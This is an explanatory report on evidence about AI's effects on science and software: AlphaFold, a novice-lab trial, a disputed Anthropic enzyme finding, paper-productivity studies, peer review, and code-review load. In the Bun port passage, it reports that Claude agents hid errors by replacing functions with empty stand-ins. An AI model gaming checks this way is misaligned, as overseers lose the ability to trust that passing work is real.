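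$\kappa_t$ stayed close to zero before 2021 and rose afterwards. One estimate for the whole period after the release is 0.201, an increase of $e^{0.201}-1\approx 22\%$. The increase is between 16% and 25% depending on how Hill and Stein count papers that cover several proteins, and it reaches 35 to 40% by 2024. The estimates fall to between 7% and 17% if they also count proteins with a moderately similar solved relative as solved. These increases are all relative to proteins that already had a structure. Some of the difference could come from scientists moving away from familiar proteins, so the estimates do not mean that biologists produced a third more research overall.

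*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) finds a similar change of direction among scientists who solve protein structures. Before AlphaFold, the share of their projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. This estimate assumes that the decline would have continued at the same rate, but the change was concentrated where AlphaFold should matter most, in papers that cite it and among proteins for which it makes high-confidence predictions.

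A third study, by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than a baseline of other structural biologists, but published only 2.5% more papers. The higher number of structures is compatible with the flat total that Hill and Stein report, because the most productive laboratories may have been the first to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers to reduce this problem, but say they cannot establish cause. The Innovation Growth Lab, which produced the study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind and says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

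AlphaFold spread quickly. According to Sun and colleagues, papers citing it accounted for 20.5% of the new structures submitted in 2024. Its adoption followed the S-shaped curve of many earlier technologies, growing rapidly and then levelling off, and data from the first 18 months were enough to predict the levelling. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that AlphaFold's effect on how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists weakened between 2022 and 2024, and attributed this to simpler versions of the tool and better tutorials.

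### Why drug research has not followed

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so many people expected AlphaFold to speed up the search for medicines. An early step is to test whether candidate molecules attach to a chosen protein. Hill and Stein counted these tests in a public database and found no increase for the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had revealed. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies never publish many of their tests, so the count could have missed an increase inside the industry.

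A shortage of useful proteins is an unlikely explanation. A US National Institutes of Health programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of these. Hill and Stein think it more likely that companies need to know more than a protein's shape. Before spending money on a protein, companies want evidence that it contributes to a disease, which requires experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking proteins with newly revealed shapes to disease did increase sharply, mostly from 2023. If Hill and Stein are right, drug research should increase some years later.

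### Help at the laboratory bench

AlphaFold is a specialised tool for trained scientists, whereas general chatbots could help people who lack laboratory skills. That would be useful in teaching, but it worries biosecurity researchers because some of those skills could be used to cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Seventy-six could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biological questions.

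The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, which was not a significant difference. With so few successes, however, the trial could have missed even a large effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI's effect could therefore range from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it, although a benefit is more probable than harm.

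The AI group did best on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through each task. But the models often recommended the wrong materials for a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. That makes sense if the hard part was the hand movements, which are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less useful, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

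The trial provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise a bad recommendation. It is also out of date as a measure of the best AI, and nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with 2026 models. Newer models probably choose materials better, but a person still has to do the bench work.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

A project at Anthropic suggests that a laboratory of experienced biologists can get much more out of AI. In spring 2026 the company set up a biology group with its own laboratory. On 23 September, Anthropic announced one of the group's first results in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), saying that Claude had reached it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA and later turned into a widely used tool for editing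 genes.

The scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and filed a report for people to review. The company's scientists then studied the system, which comes from viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the repeats are highly active during an infection.

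Nobody yet knows what the system does. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that it might be a new mechanism for gene editing, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said he had put drafts of his dissertation and other material about the system into his private account. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken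 his work. He suggested that information about his work might have reached the model in training or, more plausibly in his view, that the company's scientists might have contributed more knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin gives some support to the second explanation, pointing out that four of the six people behind the work are senior molecular biologists and that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Yoon and colleagues say the session records show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. That is good evidence that an agent noticed the pattern during the search, but it doesn't show what the model had learned beforehand or how much the scientists' expertise shaped the choice of where to look. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, the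 company holds the most relevant evidence.

It would be misleading to compare 21 hours of searching with the research for a doctorate, because the search produced a pattern whose function still has to be worked out through slow laboratory experiments. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London regards Claude's freedom to judge what was interesting as a real change, but says that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

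### How much time faster discovery saves

Hill and Stein divide drug development into four stages: finding a protein that matters in a disease, finding a molecule that acts on it, studying the molecule's safety (mostly in animals) and running clinical trials in people. The process typically takes 10 to 15 years. The uses of AI described so far belong to the first two stages. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier projects in which groups of AI agents proposed drug candidates that laboratory experiments then supported, but a candidate at that point still needs years of safety studies and trials. Hill and Stein consider it too early to expect drugs based on AlphaFold's new structures even to have entered trials.

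An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, of which discovery takes $D=2$ and everything afterwards takes $R=10$. If AI makes discovery $s$ times faster, the total becomes

$$T = \frac{D}{s} + R.$$

With $s=10$, discovery takes 0.2 years and the whole process 10.2.

| Change (invented example) | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | None |
| Discovery ten times faster | 10.2 years | 1.8 years (15%) |
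| Discovery instant | 10 years | 2 years (17%) |
| Later stages twice as fast | 7 years | 5 years (42%) |
| Every stage ten times faster | 1.2 years | 10.8 years (90%) |

Even an infinitely capable discovery system would save only two years, while doubling the speed of the later stages would save five. The HIV drug saquinavir shows that the later stages can move faster. Researchers first reported the structure of its target protein in 1989, and US regulators approved the drug in 1995. Hill and Stein attribute this unusually short six-year timeline to the accelerated reviews that regulators created because of the AIDS epidemic.

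The table leaves out failure, which may be where AI can help most. Suppose, again for illustration, that one in ten drugs entering trials eventually reaches patients. If AI chose better candidates and raised this to two in ten, companies would need half as many attempts for each approved drug, although each trial would take as long as before. The success rate of AI-designed drugs in each phase of trials is therefore a better measure of progress than how quickly they are designed. It also takes much longer to measure, since each drug has to finish a phase before it counts.

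### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei made the best-known prediction of rapid change in a 2024 essay, which Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) quote in *AI in Science*. He expects AI to compress the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. That period would begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Hassabis has said that designing a drug, which now takes ten years on average, might eventually take months or even weeks. The economist Daron Acemoglu leaves such effects out of his growth estimates because he considers large AI-driven advances in science unlikely within ten years. Agrawal and colleagues think it is too early to say who is right, but note that optimistic predictions help the heads of AI companies raise money.

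Amodei's figures imply roughly a tenfold acceleration. For a single drug, that matches the last row of the table, so laboratory experiments, animal studies, trials and regulatory review would all have to speed up along with discovery. Robots could do some of the laboratory work, and Anthropic says it is investing in ways for agents to operate equipment safely. But Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. Clinical trials may be even harder to shorten. Trials of the HIV drugs could measure how much virus remained in a patient's blood, but testing whether a treatment prevents a slow disease over five years takes five years, unless doctors and regulators accept an earlier sign that it works.

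Progress in biology is broader than the time one drug takes, however. Laboratories can pursue many projects at once, and basic research doesn't have to wait for clinical trials. Agrawal and colleagues describe the productivity of science as a product,

$$\omega = \alpha\beta\gamma\delta,$$

whose four factors stand for how well scientists generate questions, generate ideas, design possible solutions and test them. In this model, a tenfold gain in any one factor raises the whole tenfold if the others hold steady. That is far more hopeful than adding up years, because a better design can make each experiment more informative as well as quicker to start. But the other factors may not hold steady. If AI produces ten times as many designs and laboratories can test only as many as before, the productivity of testing limits the result.

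AlphaFold is the best available check on these models, and it supports the more cautious reading. It provided a free, rough substitute for a $100,000 measurement for almost every known protein, but within three years research on the affected proteins had grown by only 35 to 40% relative to the rest. A general AI that could also plan experiments and interpret their results might do more, but it would depend on the same laboratories and clinics.

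## Papers, careers and peer review in science

AlphaFold changed how biologists study proteins, and machine-made proofs surprised mathematicians, but most scientists don't work on proteins or proofs. To find out whether AI has changed science as a whole, researchers have searched millions of papers for signs of its use and compared scientists who use it with those who don't. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as using AI and how they make the comparison.

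### The careers of scientists who use AI

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. To find papers that used AI, they trained BERT, a language model, on articles from AI journals and conferences, then ran it on the title and abstract of every paper. Against experts' labels, BERT had an F1-score of 0.875, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses AI papers or wrongly flags others. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

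Few of these papers involve chatbots. The most common methods include much older statistical techniques, such as support vector machines and principal component analysis, although large language models are also in the top 15. The study therefore mostly covers the use of AI as a research tool over four decades, and provides little evidence about the systems of 2026.

On average, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead their first project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

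Selection could explain much of this. Ambitious scientists, or those in rich laboratories, may adopt new tools first and would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI users, which they take as evidence that AI itself contributes. They concede that they cannot fully establish cause, and scientists with similar early careers may still differ in ambition or in the quality of their supervisors.

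The study also identifies AI users only by their AI papers, so scientists who write more papers are more likely to be counted as AI users. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, whoever wrote it, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 31% chance of at least one AI paper, while a scientist with five would have less than a 4% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI didn't increase their output. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern among scientists who publish continuously over several years, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

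The estimates also changed a lot during the research. In the first version, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024), AI users published only 67% more papers but led projects four years earlier. That version covered 67.9 million papers, more than a million of them classed as AI papers. Both results kept the same direction when the sample changed, but their sizes are only rough.

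### Whether science is narrowing

Hao and colleagues also asked whether AI papers cover a smaller range of topics. They used a second language model, SPECTER 2.0, to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of $n$ papers at points $p_1,\dots,p_n$, they defined the "knowledge extent" as

$$KE=\max_{1\le i\le n}\lVert p_i-c\rVert_2,\qquad c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i,$$

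which is the distance from the average paper $c$ to the paper farthest from it. Over many samples, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. They found a gap in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. The likeliest reason is data, because scientists apply AI mostly where data are plentiful. Papers that cite the same AI paper also cite one another 22% less than papers that share a non-AI source, which suggests that researchers crowd around a popular result without building on each other's work.

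However, this compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed the natural sciences as a whole. They could if they became common and displaced broader work. Some of the gap may also come from shared technical language, since two papers that mention neural networks could end up close together even if one is about tumours and the other about rocks.

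*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks how much papers differ in their use of scientific terms, using the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. It compares how often random pairs of papers use each term and scores the distance between them from 0 (identical use) to 1 (no terms in common). The average distance stayed flat in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell steadily, but the fall began long before ChatGPT, as the field concentrated on deep learning, and has slowed slightly since 2021.

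Papers in the health and life sciences became more alike much faster after 2022, mostly because journals had standardised their formats. The trend had seemed to confirm fears about language models, but most of it disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions. The measure could still miss a modest narrowing within specialities, because two random papers share so few terms that the average difference between papers is always close to 1.

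Other evidence suggests that AI can broaden research. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on novelty and citations, though the results depended on how researchers used it. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, since each paper can be new in some respect while the papers together cluster around the same data-rich subjects.

### Language models and the number of papers

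Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how scientists' output changed after they began using AI for writing. They collected 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers share work before peer review. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite old abstracts and recorded which words became more or less common. They counted a scientist as having adopted language models from the first abstract their detector flagged. After adoption, output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to scientists who had not adopted.

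Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption can produce a gain where none exists. If a detector flags each paper with probability $p$, the chance of at least one flag in a month with $n$ papers is

$$q(n)=1-(1-p)^n,$$

which rises with $n$. A scientist's first flag therefore tends to come in a busy month. The months before it contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to be quiet ones. Suppose that a scientist averages one paper a month, with random variation (a Poisson distribution), and that the detector flags 15% of papers at random. In the month before the first flag, expected output is $1-p=0.85$ papers. Afterwards it returns to 1, an apparent gain of 18% from a detector that detects nothing.

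Renault and colleagues then repeated the study with meaningless flags. When they flagged every abstract that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find", the average estimated gain was 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, almost the same as the 0.36 they got with a copy of the real detector. They claim that this design cannot show an effect of language models, though one may exist.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues replied that the problem was real but too small to explain their result. Since the false gain grows with the share of papers flagged, they compared their detector with one that flagged papers at random at the same rate. They also tried designs that avoid the problem.

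| Comparison | Higher output among adopters |
|---|---|
| Original estimate for arXiv | 36% |
| Beyond what random flags at the same rate produce | 13% or 20%, depending on how strict the detector is |
| First half of 2024 against first half of 2022, for people flagged in 2023 | 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector is |
| Against a control group that includes later adopters | 7% |

The new estimates are all positive but well below the original 36%, and each has a weakness. The comparison between 2022 and 2024 has no control group, so it includes any general rise in output. The 7% estimate is probably too low because some of the control group later adopted language models. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that any of the figures is causal. A scientist with several projects nearly ready has more reason to try a writing tool, but would soon have published more even without it.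 A gain of roughly 7 to 25% is a reasonable estimate for the models available up to mid-2024, though some of it may reflect which scientists chose to use them.

In the original study, scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest gains, from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. This pattern makes sense because a writing tool should help most when someone writes in a second language. But if people who write in a second language use AI more, the detector will flag more of their papers, and the dating problem will inflate their gains more.

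### Polished writing as a sign of quality

Another of Kusumegi and colleagues' findings may matter more to journals, and the criticism of the dating method does not affect it. They measured each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

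Good academic prose used to take effort and familiarity with a subject, so a busy editor could treat it as a rough sign of careful work. A language model can now produce it for any paper. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation or university instead, which would cancel some of the benefit of these models to scientists who write in a second language.

Grant reviewers may still be rewarding polished writing. A team that includes Yifan Qian found that proposals with more AI assistance were more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*, these proposals were also less novel, even compared with others by the same scientist. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), Qian speculates that reviewers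 prefer incremental projects that look easy to carry out, and that language models help applicants write proposals that fit this preference. If he is right, AI could narrow research by influencing which projects get funded, long before the effect is visible in the topics of published papers.

Word choice is becoming a less reliable way to spot AI. Bekkerman and colleagues tracked 14,484 common English words and found that 796, such as "underscore", surged after 2022, while another 71 rose and then dropped. "Delve", the most notorious, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025 as the models changed and authors learned to avoid it. A detector trained on GPT-3.5's vocabulary will probably miss a growing share of AI-written text.

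### Larger teams or smaller ones

AI might shrink research teams by doing work that once needed several people, but the evidence is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had 1.33 (19%) fewer authors on average. They had 31% fewer junior scientists (1.99 rather than 2.89), but only 11% fewer established ones. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, found the opposite in proposals to a large international funding agency. Projects that used AI involved larger teams, took on more kinds of task and spent a larger share of their budgets on people. Their scientific results were only modestly better, mostly among the most successful projects.

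One of the two studies counts the staff a project plans to pay, as described in its proposal, while the other counts the people credited on a paper for one result. AI papers may also be more computational than average, and computational work often needs fewer people than laboratory work.

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, offers a model in which both results can be right at different times. AI makes research cheaper, so a laboratory takes on more of it and needs more people. It also takes over some of their tasks. If AI does a share $\sigma$ of the tasks, the number of team members besides the leader is proportional to

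$$\frac{1-\sigma}{c^{\,1/(1-\beta)}},\qquad c=1-(1-r)\sigma,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a unit of research, $r$ is the cost of AI relative to a person and $\beta$ measures how well a laboratory can grow under one leader. With Fourie's benchmark values of $r=0.1$ and $\beta=0.6$, in a field where AI could eventually do every task except the leader's, the model gives the following numbers.

| Share of tasks done by AI | Team members, relative to no AI |
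|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.2 |
| 93% | 6.5 (the peak) |
| 99% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 0 |

The sixfold rise looks too large for real universities, which cannot expand whenever research becomes cheaper. But a rise followed by a fall is plausible, so growing teams are poor evidence that AI will not replace researchers. Fields that depend on physical experiments would peak later or never, because people would still have to do part of the work.

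Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper up to the end of 2025. He expected this because researchers had only just begun to use AI agents. A survey in February and March 2026 found that 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used agents for coding, and that the surge in use had begun in late December. Fourie predicts that teams in number theory and theoretical computer science will stop growing after 2028, or after 2027 if people adopt new capabilities immediately. These dates depend on assumed values for $r$ and $\beta$ and on METR's time horizons for software, which may be a poor guide to research. If scientists eventually hand only 80 to 100% of suitable tasks to AI, team size peaks in just half of his simulations. He has committed to testing his prediction with records up to the end of 2029.

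The division of labour within teams may already be changing. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) studied 117,211 papers in *PLOS ONE*, which lists what each author did under 14 headings. After ChatGPT's release, fewer authors shared each task than the earlier trend implied, and individual authors did a narrower range of tasks. Teams whose members had never worked together before changed much more than established teams. The study covers one journal and has no data on who used a language model, so other changes since 2022 could have contributed. Bekkerman and colleagues found that average team sizes mostly continued their earlier upward trends, except in computer science papers from Asia, where growth accelerated.

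### The load on reviewers

Every extra paper needs an editor and, if it seems promising, several reviewers. At ICLR in 2024, the 7,243 submissions required about 28,000 reviews, or nearly four each. Reviewers are mostly other researchers, so the time available for reviewing does not automatically grow with the number of papers.

The AI Task Force of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, examined 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review*. Submissions have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's launch, and the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III* attributes most of the increase to AI-generated text of lower quality than human writing. Editors reject most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, and rarely invite resubmission. More than 30% of the reviews show some AI involvement,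 which could range from a corrected sentence to a judgment written entirely by a chatbot.

If the journal still publishes the same number of papers, a 42% rise in submissions cuts the average paper's chance of acceptance by about 30%. The extra submissions mainly take up time, especially for editors, who have to identify the weak papers. They do not by themselves make the published papers worse. But *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which is about the journal's experience, describes an "emerging crisis in peer review" in its subtitle.

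Bekkerman and colleagues report that some journals now require authors either to confirm that they did not use language models or to explain in detail where they did. Scholarly organisations, they report, have banned or greatly restricted the use of these models in peer review. They think policy still lags behind researchers' incentives to use AI. A ban is also hard to enforce, because a reviewer can paste a confidential manuscript into a chatbot without the editor knowing. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, instead proposes openly using a trained language model as a structured first reviewer. That would save time, but authors could run the same kind of model on their drafts and revise until the drafts passed, without improving the research.

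So far there is little sign that the papers journals accept have become worse. About half the papers in Bekkerman and colleagues' sample came from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, and their use of scientific terms kept rising, as it did in the other papers. Variety of vocabulary showed no significant break in any discipline. But these are measures of writing, and a fluent paper with invented data would do well on both. Checking whether accepted results have become less reliable would require repeating experiments or waiting for retractions, which can take years.

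### The gap between companies and universities

Most scientists in these studies used AI that was cheap or easy to obtain. Support vector machines can run on an ordinary computer, and Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in mid-2024, when the main tools were early chatbots. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) notes that the use of AI models has grown almost exponentially across science for well over a decade, which looks more like gradual spread than a sudden break.

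The most striking results came from a different kind of research, done inside an AI company. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have cost an outside customer millions of dollars in computing. The company produced its 722 mathematical manuscripts with a model it had not released, so a university mathematician with the same idea could not have run the same search with a grant of any size.

The gap is much smaller for everyday work. Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, wrote his paper on research teams without coauthors, using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies sell to the public. Academics can therefore share in the productivity gains, while a few companies decide which hard problems receive the largest searches. Those searches will barely affect the results of studies that average over millions of papers. Even if OpenAI had published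 all its manuscripts in journals, they would have added less than 0.002% to the number of papers that Hao and colleagues examined.

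## Code written and software released

Computers can check much of the work in programming, as in mathematics, and AI tools have already greatly increased the amount of code programmers write. But code is only useful once someone has checked it, released it and found people who want to use it, and the increase gets smaller over these steps.

### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Zig requires programmers to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust frees memory automatically, and its compiler catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

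Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that Bun's original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked on the rewrite at the same time. For each piece of code, one instance wrote it, two others looked for faults and a fourth corrected them. Sumner mostly watched the agents and changed their instructions when they went wrong. At first they overwrote each other's work, and later they got rid of error messages by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. After 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms, and Sumner merged it into the main code. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but says the team would never have attempted it by hand.

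A port like this is close to an ideal task for AI. The old program defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide which features to build. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, worked on both versions because the team had written them in a third language, TypeScript. A company building a new product has no such reference to compare it with.

The million new lines made only a modest difference to users. The new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2 to 5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks. The port also broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team says it has fixed. When Anthropic's Claude Code switched to the new version in June, it started 10% faster on Linux but "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, confirmed in July that Claude Code contained the Rust version. Two months after the merge, other users could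 still get the new version only as a preview.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

Sumner's estimate of a year compares the port with a project that never happened. METR made a better comparison in early 2025 with a randomised trial of 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39%. According to O'Reilly, they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools in that trial are now well over a year old, so the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

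METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Dubach, a blogger who summarises the results, reports that 57 developers completed more than 800 tasks. Those who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include a possible slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

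These were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful. METR (2026) calls the results an unreliable signal and thinks the refusals probably made its estimate of the speedup too low. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against quoting the 18% as a measured gain, which some posts have done. Continuing to quote the 19% slowdown as a description of today's tools would be equally wrong. Since few developers will now agree to work without AI, researchers mostly have to compare what people did before and after they adopted it.

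### What a pull request measures

Programmers save their work in small bundles of changes called commits. When a change is ready, they open a pull request so that colleagues can review it and merge it into the main code. The team later packages the merged changes as a release that people can install.

The number of pull requests is a poor measure of value, though companies like to count them because the number is easy to collect. A single request can be anything from a spelling correction to a rebuilt payment system. A programmer can also split one change into three, or introduce a bug in one request and get credit for fixing it in another. Even a large, correct change may add a feature nobody wants.

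### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

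Some of this increase could have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. Their preferred estimate comes from the model

$$\log y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\beta A_{it}+\gamma\log(1+C_{i,t-1})+\varepsilon_{it},$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests by developer $i$ in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ captures the developer's usual level and $\delta_t$ captures anything that affected the whole company that month. $A_{it}$ equals 1 in months when the developer used AI, $C_{i,t-1}$ is the number of lines that AI had written for them by the previous month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. The estimate for $\beta$ is 0.11, a jump of about 12% on adoption. At the level of use in April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, and $e^{0.38}\approx1.46$. On this estimate, AI accounts for a gain of 46%, well short of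 the doubling in the raw figures.

Even the 46% estimate is uncertain. Productive developers accumulate more AI-written lines, so part of $\gamma$ may reflect their own productivity rather than the effect of AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because this company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and not clearly different from zero, in older ones.

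The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. These figures don't show what the added code was worth, since AI may simply write longer code. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Uber used up its AI budget in four months.

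### Code review as a bottleneck

The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment.

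Coarse measures of quality held up. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% at the start to 85% by the end, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After an AI-written change, the developer was no more likely to fix a bug next than to add a feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the merge rate means less once reviewers are approving changes without comment, and these measures miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. He et al. say they cannot rule out such problems.

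The records also show that reviewers did not get faster. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Average waits fell mainly because more code bypassed careful human review.

Other projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, where 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI by the end of the period. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may have caused it. Reviewers wrote fewer comments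 per thousand lines on every kind of change. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied, 79% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI received no outside review or comment. Contributors with little ownership of the code had their pull requests merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although one would expect them to need more scrutiny.

### From code to releases

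The data from He and colleagues end when code is merged. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work past that point, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code. It distinguishes between autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, interactive agents, which work alongside a developer, and autonomous agents, which complete a task alone.

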